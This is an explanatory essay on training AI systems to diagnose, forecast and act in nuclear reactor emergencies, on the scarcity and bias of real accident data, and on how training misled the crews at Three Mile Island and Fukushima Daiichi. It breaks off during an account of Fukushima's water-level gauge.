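# Training AI to respond to nuclear reactor emergencies, and the limits of the training data

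## What a reactor emergency requires, and how a machine could learn it

A nuclear reactor emergency is a failure or disturbance that threatens the cooling of the reactor's fuel, or the barriers that keep its radioactive material inside the plant. Plants have automatic protection systems, and control-room crews who follow written procedures and practise on simulators. Researchers have been training machine-learning systems, which fit their behaviour to examples instead of following hand-written rules, to do parts of the crew's work: recognising what has failed, predicting what the plant will do next, and recommending or carrying out actions. Serious accidents are rare, so the examples come almost entirely from computer simulations and documents. It is not yet known whether a system trained this way would be reliable in a real accident, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of the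 work it does.

### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

A reactor makes its heat by fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, and inserting the control rods stops fission within seconds. But the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay, which nobody can switch off. This decay heat is 6 or 7% of the reactor's previous power one second after shutdown, 1.5 or 2% after an hour, and 0.4 to 1% after a day, depending partly on how long and how hard the reactor had run. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which gives the higher figures, says a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 70 megawatts of heat immediately after shutdown. By the same figures, it still produces 10 megawatts a day later, enough to boil away about four litres of water every second. Failure to remove this heat destroyed reactor cores at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima Daiichi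 in 2011.

Engineers call the failure that starts an accident sequence the initiating event, and a few of these come up often in the research. One is the loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its page *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA)*, defines as a breach in the reactor's pressure boundary through which water escapes faster than the plant can replace it.

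In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, hot water from the core runs through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators and boils a separate body of water outside them. In a steam generator tube rupture, one of these tubes breaks and radioactive water from the core's circuit leaks into the steam side, from which it could escape the building. The crew have to work out which steam generator is leaking, isolate it, and lower the pressure in the core's circuit until the leak stops. Early on, a tube rupture can look much like a small LOCA, since pressure and water level fall in both.

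The third is station blackout, which Idaho National Laboratory's *LOOP Glossary* (LOOP stands for loss of offsite power) defines as the complete loss of alternating-current power to a unit's safety switchboards. This happens when both the grid supply and the on-site emergency supply fail. The definition excludes supplies that run off the station's batteries, so instruments may keep working until the batteries run out.

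### What happens automatically and what the crew must do

Automatic systems handle most of the response in the first minutes. Sensors compare pressures, temperatures and water levels with fixed limits, and if enough separate channels show that the plant has crossed a limit, the protection system acts. Its most basic action is the reactor trip, or scram, which *Westinghouse RPS System Description* defines as a rapid shutdown that can be automatic or manual. In Westinghouse plants, a trip typically involves 40 to 60 clusters of control rods. Another action is safety injection, which forces extra water into the core's circuit. In one plant design that the NRC describes, a single safeguards signal has to trip the reactor and its coolant pumps, set the valves of the emergency water tanks, and start sealing the containment, the strong building around the reactor.

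Regulation partly determines how much time this gives the crew. In *Early initiation of safety systems*, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors that safety systems should keep a facility within safe limits for about 30 minutes without any operator action. This is a standard for designers, and crews still act within the half hour. It also fits some situations badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international safety standards, warns in its guide to operating procedures that when a reactor is already shut down, for example for maintenance, many automatic signals may be inhibited and instruments limited, while operators may have to act quickly.

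The crew first confirm that the automatic actions took place, then bring the plant back to normal or to a safe and lasting shutdown. They follow emergency operating procedures, which are meant to prevent damage to the fuel. In the older, event-based procedures, the crew identify the accident and then follow the instructions for it. The IAEA points out that analysts have studied only a finite number of events, and that most of these procedures assume an event will unfold in a predetermined way. The procedures also have no links between them, which leaves a crew without a predefined method if two accidents happen at once, such as a steam-line break and a LOCA. The agency therefore prefers symptom-based procedures, in which the crew respond to the state of the plant, such as whether the core is covered and whether heat is leaving it, and do not need to know the cause.

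Once fuel damage is imminent or under way, crews turn to severe accident management guidelines, and their priority changes from saving the fuel to keeping the containment intact. The IAEA's *Accident Management Programmes for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) explains that these guidelines are less prescriptive because the condition of the plant, the availability of equipment and the outcome of any action may all be highly uncertain. The guidelines can prescribe a step when its benefit is not in doubt. Otherwise, they should offer a range of actions with the good and bad consequences of each, and leave the decision to the control room and a technical support centre.

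The automatic layer uses fixed logic, with thresholds that engineers chose in advance. A machine would therefore mainly need to learn the crew's tasks, which get harder the further an accident departs from those the procedure writers analysed.

### Three tasks, judged in three ways

A correct response involves identifying what is happening, forecasting what will follow, and choosing actions. A system can be good at any one of these and poor at the others.

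Identification produces a label, such as "tube rupture", perhaps with a location and a size. Experimenters test it on events whose true labels they know, and usually score it by accuracy, the share of events labelled correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how long the answer took, which mistakes were dangerous, or unknown-event detection, the ability to report that an event belongs to none of the classes in the training data. The last omission seems to us the most serious, because a program that must pick from a fixed list of accidents is built much like an event-based procedure and shares its weaknesses. It also relies on diagnosing the event, which the move to symptom-based procedures was meant to spare crews.

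Forecasting produces numbers: the pressure in an hour, the water level tomorrow. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues

 (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, give a typical example. They trained a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slower physics code, on simulated accidents at a South Korean reactor design, the OPR1000. They kept 1,100 of their 11,000 simulations aside and compared the model's 72-hour forecasts with them. Their main score is R²:

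R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, which Jeong and colleagues count as a failure. The "true values" are the output of the physics code, so a perfect forecast would also reproduce the code's errors. The model receives the timetable of pump failures and crew actions as an input, so it forecasts what the plant will do given those actions but does not determine which actions the crew should take.

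Several sequences of actions may save the same plant, so experimenters can't check a program's choices against a single correct answer. They have to judge the result by whether temperatures and pressures stayed within limits, and whether the plant reached what the IAEA calls a long term safe stable state, with the chain reaction stopped and the basic safety functions secure for a long time. In a severe accident, they judge instead by whether the containment stayed intact and the release was small. These aims can conflict, because venting the containment relieves its pressure and may save it, but lets radioactive gas out. Someone has to decide how to weigh the two before anyone can score a program.

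### How the machine learns

Most systems for identification and forecasting use supervised learning. The programmer supplies examples with the right answers, and the training process adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers come close to the right ones. For identification, an example might be ten minutes of instrument readings labeled with the name of the accident. For forecasting, the right answer is the next reading in the series.

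Reinforcement learning is suited to choosing actions. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. It needs a very large number of attempts, many of them disastrous, so it has to train in a simulator. The program learns how the simulated plant behaves, even where the real plant behaves differently, and it gives no weight to anything the designer left out of the reward.

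Language models learn to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and further training teaches them to answer questions and follow instructions. In a control room, such a model might find the relevant procedure, summarise alarms or propose a next step.

All three depend on the training distribution, which is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. Frequency matters because if one simulation in a thousand shows a large break, the program can get large breaks wrong with almost no effect on its score. Distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones in which people later use the program.

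Suppose engineers train a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on simulated pipe breaks between 1 and 10 cm across, along with tube ruptures and steam-line breaks. They test it on simulations they had set aside, and it labels 99% of them correctly. Then a 20 cm break occurs. The area of a hole grows with the square of its diameter, so this break has four times the area of the largest one in the training data, and at the same pressure the pipe loses water roughly four times as fast. The classifier still returns one of its labels, and may give it a high probability, because an ordinary classifier can only divide probability among the labels on its list.

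The label could well be right. If rapid pressure loss was always labeled "pipe break" in training, an even faster loss may get the same label. But if the fastest events in training were steam-line breaks, the classifier may choose that label instead. We can't tell from the 99% which will happen, because every pipe break in the test was also between 1 and 10 cm.

### Four kinds of novelty

The 20 cm break is a fairly mild departure from the training data. Real emergencies can differ from that data in at least four ways, and a system's success with one kind of difference is only weak evidence that it can handle the others.

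- A known event with new values: a larger break, a later pump failure, a different starting power. Experimenters can test this by leaving part of a range out of training.
- A new combination of known failures, such as a steam-line break and a LOCA together. Simulators can produce these, but the number grows quickly. Ten items of equipment that either work or fail allow 1,024 patterns, before anyone varies the timing.
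- An event type never modelled. Experimenters can imitate this by withholding a type they know about, which is an imperfect stand-in for one that nobody thought of.
- Faulty or missing instruments. The event may be entirely familiar while the readings are wrong or absent. The IAEA asks plants to prepare for instruments that fail through loss of power or harsh conditions, and suggests simple calculations or precalculated graphs as substitutes.

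Whether an event is novel depends on the training set. Jeong and colleagues simulated a single family of accidents, the total loss of the system that cools the plant's pumps and other components. An ordinary steam generator tube rupture would be a new type of event for their model, although physics codes can easily simulate one. Their setup also makes it hard to test the model on new values, because they rescaled each instrument reading to run from 0 to 1 using the lowest and highest values in all 11,000 simulations, including the test cases. No test reading can therefore fall outside that range, although a reading from a real plant could.

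The kinds also occur together. A blackout that outlasts the batteries cuts off the instrument readings during an accident, and a model that handles blackouts well when it has every reading may do badly without them.

### Where the examples come from

Most of the data comes from simulation. System codes, the physics programs that calculate how a whole plant behaves, can generate thousands of simulated accidents, each correctly labeled. Full-scope simulators, the replica control rooms in which crews train, can add data on human actions. But a real plant may behave differently from the simulator. Engineers call this difference the simulation-to-plant gap, and testing on more runs of the same simulator cannot measure it.

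Language models learn about reactor emergencies mainly from public text, such as regulations, textbooks, accident reports and safety guides. This text covers far more kinds of event than any one set of simulations, but much of it is general, and the IAEA wants severe accident guidelines to take account of the details of the individual plant. It is unclear how useful general knowledge will be to a model that has to advise on particular valves, in whatever condition the accident has left them.

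Plant records come from real equipment and crews, so they avoid the gap between simulation and plant, at least for the plant that produced them. Their value for training depends on how many emergencies they contain and how severe those were.

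## How many real emergencies have been recorded

### Reactor-years and damaged cores

An IAEA table updated in July 2026 lists the world's 417 operating power reactors by age. Their ages add up to about 13,900 reactor-years, including years when a reactor stood idle. This sum leaves out reactors that have closed permanently, so the full total is larger, probably around 20,000.

By the usual count, accidents have destroyed or badly damaged the cores of five power reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi. A wider count would add a few early plants where some of the fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966.

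Even five is too high a count of the cases a developer could use. The same earthquake and tsunami struck all three Fukushima reactors, so their accidents are closer to one event than to three. The reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima also worked differently from the pressurised water reactor, which is the most common type. Developers have only one example of severe core damage at a pressurised water reactor, from 1979.

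### Trips, ruptures and leaks in the United States

Lesser emergencies are more common, and the United States publishes good counts of them. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) is based on engineers' reading of the official report on every unplanned trip of a running commercial reactor from 1988 to 2022. The data cover 3,125 reactor critical years, each equal to 8,760 hours with the chain reaction running. Pressurised water reactors account for about two thirds of this time.

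| Event | 1988–2022 | Of these, 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| General transient (a trip whose cause did not directly impair the removal of decay heat) | 3,007 | 437 |
| Loss of feedwater | 223 | 25 |
| Loss of offsite power | 91 | 17 |
| Very small LOCA | 5 | 0 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 3 | 0 |
| Safety relief valve stuck open, pressurised water reactors only | 2 | 0 |

General transients averaged nearly one per reactor critical year over the whole period. By 2022 the rate had fallen to about 0.4, so better operation also means less new data for training.

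Tube ruptures show how slowly examples of a real accident arrive. Johnson and Ma estimate their frequency from the three ruptures in the 1,962 critical years that pressurised water reactors had run by the end of 2020:

frequency = (3 + 0.5) / 1,962 = 0.00178 per reactor critical year

The extra half event is a statistical convention that keeps the estimate above zero for events that have not happened yet. US pressurised water reactors ran for a combined 56.8 critical years in 2022. At 0.00178 ruptures per critical year, the country can expect about 0.10 tube ruptures a year, or about one every ten years. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only three events. Its probability distribution gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between one every five years and one every 32. There were no ruptures from 2013 to 2022, which is consistent with the estimated frequency, as it gives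 about a one in three chance of none in that period. The same calculation for very small LOCAs, across both types of US reactor, gives one every 12 years.

Researchers usually train programs on hundreds or thousands of simulated accidents. The forecasting model for the South Korean OPR1000 had 11,000 simulations of a single family of accidents. At one tube rupture every ten years, the United States would need a thousand years to record a hundred. Pooling every country's records would still provide few examples. If we apply the US frequency to 20,000 reactor-years, and treat every reactor as a pressurised water reactor, we get about 36 tube ruptures in the history of nuclear power.

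No US commercial reactor has suffered a large break in a main coolant pipe, and Johnson and Ma have no group for larger LOCAs. Zero events in 3,125 critical years suggests only that the frequency is probably below about one in a thousand per critical year, which is too loose a limit to be of much use. Analysts therefore rely on expert judgement and on models of how cracks grow in pipes. The NRC ran such a model for one plant's pipe weld, under both typical and pessimistic assumptions about the stress left by welding, and no simulated pipe broke badly enough to cause a LOCA of any size. For another weld, a few simulated pipes did break, the first after about 35 years. The large LOCA is a standard accident in safety analysis, but a program trained to recognise one learns entirely from calculations.

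### Why the few events do not pool well

An analyst can work out how often tubes rupture just by counting ruptures, but a program needs instrument readings to recognise one, and readings from different plants are much harder to combine than counts.

Records from different reactors are hard to combine, partly because the machinery differs. A boiling water reactor makes steam in the reactor vessel, so it has no steam generator tubes to rupture. Pressurised water reactors differ in the number of steam generators, the volume of water and the pressure at which they trip, so holes of the same size produce different falls in pressure. Plants also have different instruments in different places, and not all store readings the same way. One may save a value every second, while another saves a value only when the reading has changed by more than a set amount. A program trained on both may learn to distinguish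 the archives by how they store readings.

Johnson and Ma include an event only if the reactor was critical and producing heat when it began. Their counts therefore exclude a loss of cooling during maintenance, although the IAEA's warning about inhibited signals and limited instruments applies to exactly that situation.

Plants differ noticeably even in how often they trip. Johnson and Ma fit a distribution to the rates of general transients at individual pressurised water reactors. Its mean is 0.43 per critical year, and we calculate its standard deviation as 0.34, about 80% of the mean.

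Older events also come from plants that have since changed. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) generally uses data from 2006 to 2020 to describe plants as they now run, but many initiating events were too rare for that and needed longer periods. The baseline for general transients at pressurised water reactors starts in 2016 because there are plenty of recent ones, while the baseline for steam generator tube ruptures starts in 1988 and includes only three. Many US plants have since replaced their steam generators, often with ones whose tubes are made of a more corrosion-resistant alloy. Estimates for the rarest accidents therefore rely most on data from equipment that may no longer be in use.

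### Records in words

US plants have to send the NRC a licensee event report after an unplanned trip and many lesser problems. These reports are public and consist mostly of narrative text. Anyone can search them by plant, date, type of event or keyword in the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Plant Licensee Event Reports*.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) summarises a March 2024 event at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where a transformer failed and caught fire and the reactor tripped automatically. The valves that regulate feedwater to the steam generators then switched to manual control, which blocked their automatic response to the trip. Too much water flowed into the generators and cooled the reactor's circuit. Pressure in the circuit dropped below 1,684 pounds per square inch, which triggered the safety injection signal. The pressure recovered before the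 pumps injected any water, and the crew cut the feedwater flow by hand.

Hunter's account is good for a human reader and probably useful for a language model. But a program that identifies accidents from instruments would need the pressure curve, and the account gives only one point on it. The plant's report also came out eight weeks after the event, so a model trained on this kind of text is trained on the symptoms and the explanation together, while the crew had only the symptoms.

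Turning the reports into data loses more detail. In Johnson and Ma's study, engineers label each trip with the fault that started it and any event that could have affected the removal of decay heat, but the study does not consider the order of these events, which may be the most informative part for diagnosis. Labels can also be inconsistent. Liu, Ma and Lane reviewed failures of digital control systems and found that operating experience was limited and that the records did not classify failure modes uniformly.

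The industry also keeps its own records through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which plant operators fund, and Liu and colleagues used those as well. Utilities mostly do not share the sensor histories from their plants. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) notes that real reactor datasets are hard to find in the literature and that most nuclear studies use simulated data.

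### The sensor data that outsiders can get

The best-documented exception comes from Purdue University. *PURSE Database, Purdue University Reactor Shutdown Event Database* (Richards, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes six months of recordings from the university's research reactor, PUR-1. They were taken every second, which gives roughly 15 million points for each signal. The signals include neutron flux, rod positions, radiation levels, pool temperature and power. The recordings contain several shutdowns from different power levels. Some were scrams, and others were a "gang lower", in which, as the name suggests, the rods go down together. Richards and colleagues prepared the data as a benchmark for machine learning. Researchers have to request it, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's catalogue lists its status as restricted.

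*Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025), which like PURSE uses measurements from PUR-1, points out that real signals contain noise, outliers and missing values. PURSE includes these imperfections, which most simulated data lacks. A program that handles them badly will probably also fail at a power plant, and testing it on PURSE can reveal the weakness with little effort.

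But a shutdown at PUR-1 is not an emergency. The difficult part is over once the control rods are in, whereas at a power reactor it may only be starting. PUR-1's licence limits it to 10 kilowatts of heat, so one second after shutdown its decay heat is at most about 700 watts, less than a typical electric kettle uses. At that point a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 70 megawatts, a hundred thousand times as much. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a core of sixteen fuel elements cooled by natural circulation, in which warm water rises and cooler water replaces it without a pump. The core sits in an open pool, so there is no high-pressure circuit to burst, no steam generator to leak, and no need for emergency power to keep coolant pumps running.

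A second public dataset carries the name of Qinshan, a nuclear power station in China. Wang (2021), in *Data for: Fault identification and diagnosis*, describes it as simulation results and data from a pressurised water reactor with a very small rupture in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return water to the reactor vessel. Wang does not say whether the rupture data came from the plant or from a simulator. A simulator seems much more likely, since a real rupture of that pipe would have been a loss-of-coolant accident at a commercial power station. Anyone who cites the dataset as evidence of performance on real accidents should first establish where the rupture data came from.

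### A record full of normal operation

US pressurised water reactors ran for 2,077 critical years between 1988 and 2022 and had three tube ruptures. If each rupture lasted an hour and we had readings for every second of operation, about one second in six million would belong to a rupture. Machine-learning researchers call this class imbalance, and it distorts both training and scoring.

Leaving out normal operation only slightly reduces the imbalance in the data. For pressurised water reactors, Johnson and Ma count five groups of events separately, and 1,971 of the 2,117 entries are general transients. A program that labelled every entry a general transient would be 93% accurate. One that missed every tube rupture but made no other mistakes would be 99.9% accurate.

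*Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) predicts imbalance of this kind throughout the nuclear industry, because plants run normally nearly all the time and some faults are much more common than others. It warns that programs become biased towards the common classes and do poorly on the rare ones. It calls a problem "few-shot" if there are fewer than ten labelled examples per class, and "zero-shot" if there are none. By these definitions, the US record of tube ruptures and very small LOCAs is few-shot, and that of large LOCAs is zero-shot. According to the paper, most deep-learning methods perform poorly in both conditions.

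Remedies such as giving rare examples more weight or making altered copies of them can stop a program from ignoring tube ruptures, but they add little information about them. A thousand altered copies of three events are still based on only three ruptures, each at a different plant with a different crew.

The record is also skewed towards events that ended well, which statisticians call survivorship bias. Nearly every sequence in it stopped early because the automatic systems worked or the crew stepped in. At Waterford, for example, the pressure fell and then recovered. A forecasting program trained on thousands of such histories would probably learn to predict recovery whenever pressure falls, and it would be right almost every time until an accident in which nothing stops the fall. It would also learn what happens after a crew responds well, which is a poor guide to what happens when a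 crew does not.

### Whether near misses fill the gap

Near misses arguably should count too. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how the agency identifies them. For an initiating event, analysts calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what failed. For broken or unavailable equipment, they calculate how much the condition raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Such a condition counts as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million. The threshold for initiating events is the same or higher, depending on the plant, and it screens out uncomplicated reactor trips.

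Counting near misses enlarges the sample from almost nothing to a few dozen. According to Hunter, plants submitted 165 licensee event reports in 2024. Analysts dismissed 141 at the first screening and studied the other 24. They identified ten precursors that year, including one from an inspection. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began.

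But many of these precursors would be useless as sensor data. Only two of the ten precursors in 2024 were initiating events, a trip and a loss of offsite power at the two South Texas reactors. The other eight were equipment faults. At the Catawba plant in South Carolina, for example, a failed ventilation controller compromised an emergency diesel generator for 274 days. A risk analyst would consider that serious because the generator might have been needed, but the reactor's pressures and temperatures would presumably have looked normal throughout.

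The Waterford event, by contrast, would be useful for training but did not count as a precursor on the NRC's list. It included a fire, valves in the wrong mode and a needless cooldown. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million. A developer would do better to start from the full set of reactor trips than from the NRC's list.

Precursors are useful to risk analysts because analysts already have a model that combines separate failures. They can take the frequency of lost grid power from one set of records and the failure rate of diesel generators from another, and calculate how often both happen together. Ma and colleagues supply figures of this kind for the NRC's risk models. But multiplying two probabilities does not produce the readings a crew would see during the combined event, so somebody has to simulate them.

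How much real near misses help therefore depends on the task. They help most with identification, because an accident that the crew stopped and one that they failed to stop may look the same for the first ten minutes. Readings from three thousand ordinary trips would also make an excellent test of whether a program raises false alarms, if utilities released them. For forecasting, near misses show the beginning of a sequence but little of what follows. The NRC's models gave the loss of offsite power at South Texas a 4 in a million probability of core damage, so we would expect about one in 250,000 such events to reach that point. Near misses offer almost nothing for choosing actions in a severe accident, since by definition they ended before becoming one.

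## Accidents that went beyond what crews had been trained for

At Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, neither the automatic systems nor the crews prevented severe core damage. Official investigators later reconstructed what the crews could see as the accidents developed. Both crews relied on a wrong reading, and their training had not covered that kind of error.

### Three Mile Island: a valve that stayed open

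The accident happened at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a pressurised water reactor supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. Less heat could leave the reactor's circuit, so the water there heated up and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, and within about eight seconds the reactor shut down automatically.

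The valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the circuit. The tank normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it, and crews used its water level to judge how much water the whole circuit contained. Once the pressure had dropped again, the control system cut power to the valve, which should have closed but stuck open. A light on the panel went out, so the crew believed the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) explained that the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The crew did not know that they had a small loss-of-coolant accident, which lasted more than two hours.

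The leak was hard to recognise because the water level in the pressurizer rose while the circuit as a whole was losing water. Steam was escaping from the top of the pressurizer, so the pressure fell. When it had fallen far enough, hot water elsewhere in the circuit boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer.

High-pressure injection, a form of safety injection, had started automatically. The crew had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a steam cushion, pressure in the circuit can swing suddenly. When they saw the level rising, they cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open.

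The crew had pressure and temperature readings that could have revealed the boiling, but the panel did not combine them. The relevant quantity is the subcooling margin:

subcooling margin = boiling temperature at the measured pressure − measured temperature

At about 2,200 pounds per square inch, a normal pressure for this type of reactor, water boils at roughly 650°F, so water at 605°F is about 45 degrees below boiling. If the pressure falls to about 1,600 pounds per square inch, the same water starts to boil. Someone with a table of boiling points could have worked this out, but more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first minutes, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Several instruments went off their scales. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

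Shortly after six o'clock, someone arriving for the new shift noticed high temperatures in the pipe downstream of the relief valve and closed a second valve, the block valve, which stopped the leak. About 32,000 gallons had already escaped, and the top of the core was emerging from the water.

Much of what investigators know about these hours comes from a data recorder that Babcock & Wilcox had installed temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed. The NRC did not require plants to have one, so the only detailed sensor history of severe core damage at a pressurised water reactor exists partly by luck.

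### How training led to the wrong action

Babcock & Wilcox trained operators on a simulator that could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, and its sessions did not prepare them for accidents with several failures at once. Candidates from Three Mile Island still scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing examinations. The examiners and instructors had the same understanding of accidents, so the examinations could not reveal what that understanding lacked. Testing an AI program on simulations held out from its training data has a similar limitation.

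A crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor, had already made the same mistake. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there after a loss of feedwater. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, the pressurizer level rose, and the crew stopped the injection. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the rule they followed was correct for a leak from the water-filled parts of the circuit, where pressure and level fall together. Nobody had taught them what a leak from the steam space would look like, because the vendor did not understand it. An operator who broke the rule in the vendor's certification examination would fail.

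All five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse accepted the decision to stop injection, and Derivan counts about a dozen across the two plants who made the same choice. Because they had all learned the same rule from the same vendor, each additional opinion added very little evidence that the choice was right. Developers who train several programs on one simulator and let them vote will have a similar problem.

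Davis-Besse was not damaged, largely because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978), an analyst at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that if the same event had happened at full power, it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the core would have been uncovered. He asked for new instructions to operators. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility, raised related concerns. The President's Commission found that Dunn's memo had led to no new instructions in the 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident.

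Derivan argues that the official investigations blamed the operators for doing what their training required. This is a little unfair to the President's Commission, which wrote that the verdict of "operator error" did not address the fundamental causes, and which found the same lack of understanding at the NRC, the utility and its suppliers. But the Commission still called inappropriate operator action the major factor. Derivan also has a personal stake, since he oversaw the same action. His main technical claim seems right to us, given what the simulator could not do. He also suggests that investigators understood the vendor's error and chose to leave it out, but this is speculation.

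The accident was unfamiliar to the crew, but it could have been foreseen. The Reactor Safety Study of 1974, a major government risk study, had shown that small breaks were much more likely than large ones and could have the same consequences. The President's Commission calculated from the study's figures that the United States should have expected an accident like this within the 400 reactor-years it had already accumulated. Regulators and designers had instead concentrated on large pipe breaks. A training set built on their priorities would have contained many large breaks and few, if any, stuck relief valves.

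### What a program built before 1979 would probably have done

No plant had a machine-learning system for this work in 1979, so any account of how one would have performed is inference. If developers had trained a classifier on runs of the vendor's simulator, pressure and pressurizer level would have fallen together in every LOCA it learned from. On the morning of the accident, the classifier would have received falling pressure, a rising level and a signal that the relief valve was closed. The pressure would have favoured the label "LOCA", and the level and the valve signal would have counted against it. It is hard to say which label the classifier would have chosen, but it would have had no good basis for any of them.

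The valve signal would have been particularly damaging. If the simulator's programmers set the indicator to match the valve, "closed" is true every time it appears in the training data, and the program learns to rely on it completely. To learn that the indicator can be wrong, the program would need examples in which it disagrees with the valve, and someone would have to think of creating them.

A program trained to imitate good operators would have reduced the injection, because operators who did so passed and those who did not failed. A reinforcement-learning program would probably have learned to do the same if its designers had penalised a full pressurizer, as the instructors did. It would have practised in a simulated plant where the pressurizer level never rose while the reactor was losing coolant.

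Engineers now understand leaks from the steam space, and researchers have since tested a diagnostic program on the Three Mile Island sequence. But developers know to include this accident because it happened. A fair comparison with the 1979 crew would test the program on an accident whose mechanism its developers also misunderstood, and it is hard to see how they could arrange that deliberately.

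The same day, the hot metal around the fuel also reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which burned or exploded in the containment within the first ten hours and raised the pressure there by 28 pounds per square inch. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had accepted that hydrogen would not reach significant levels for weeks after a large break. Simulations based on this assumption would not have shown such a burn. Developers also commonly filter short spikes out of sensor data as noise, which might have removed the most important containment reading of the day.

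### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1: cooling that nobody could confirm

When the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, a boiling water reactor, shut down automatically. Its diesel generators started, and its pressures and water level looked normal for a reactor that had just shut down. The tsunami came about 50 minutes after the earthquake, and by 15:41 the plant had lost all alternating-current power to Units 1 to 5. The station's batteries should have lasted eight hours, but the water also reached the equipment that distributed their power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reported that Unit 1 lost its control-room lighting, its instruments and all its cooling. The plant's owner, TEPCO (2012), said in a presentation that operators with neither alternating-current nor battery power cannot operate the systems or know the plant's condition.

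Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps, the isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor passes through pipes in a tank of water, condenses, and runs back to the reactor under gravity, while the water in the tank boils off through a vent in the building's wall. But the valves on the pipes need power. The crew had been opening and closing the condenser to control the reactor's pressure, and had just shut it off when the flooding began. The loss of battery power also produced a signal to close the condenser's isolation valves, because designers had made the circuit respond to a loss of power as it would to a broken pipe. With the panel dark, the crew could not see which valves were open.

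The operators could have looked outside for steam at the condenser's vent. According to a translated account in the Physics Forums thread *Japan Earthquake*, they set out to check the water in the condenser's tank, turned back because of radiation, and did not think of checking the vent. The account attributes this mainly to a lack of training and earlier experience in operating the condenser. CNIC, a Japanese citizens' organisation critical of nuclear power, quotes a similar finding from the government's interim investigation that nobody at the plant had many years' experience with the equipment.

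The crew later managed to open valves on the condenser, but the flow of steam dwindled and stopped, and they closed a valve again at 18:25. TEPCO has since calculated that the condenser could have continued to cool the reactor if they had left the valve open. It is less clear whether this would have saved the core, because INPO reports that conservative calculations suggest the water may have fallen below the top of the fuel as early as three hours after the earthquake, at about 17:45. Japan's atomic energy agency judged that operating the condenser early on could have avoided a core melt (JAEA 2012). The decisive period was therefore probably the first two or three hours, when the crew had the least information.

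### A water gauge that stopped measuring water

Workers gradually restored some instruments by wiring batteries together to supply 24 volts. One of the restored readings, the water level, was far too high. According to INPO, the indicated level stayed above the top of the fuel until the morning of 12 March, by which time much of the fuel had probably been damaged for many hours.

The Japanese government's Investigation Committee, in *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, explains how this could happen with instruments in working order. The gauge does not measure water depth directly. It compares the pressures at the bottom of two water-filled pipes. One pipe connects to the lower part of the reactor vessel, so its pressure depends on the amount of water there. The other, the reference leg, should always hold a column of water of the same height. The instrument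 subtracts the reference pressure from the vessel pressure and converts the difference to a level. For Unit 1, the Committee's figures give:

indicated level (mm above the top of the fuel) = −3,000 + 103 × (pressure difference in kPa + 78.5)

A difference of −78.5 kPa corresponds to the bottom of the fuel, three metres below its top. Each kilopascal of error changes the reading by about ten centimetres.

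In an accident, heat in the containment can boil away water in the reference leg. The Committee gives an example in which the reference pressure should be 90 kPa and the vessel pipe is at 60 kPa, a difference of −30 kPa. If the reference leg loses enough water to lower its pressure to 80 kPa, the difference becomes −20 kPa. The water-level reading then rises by about a metre, although the reactor has gained no water. The error can reach several metres.

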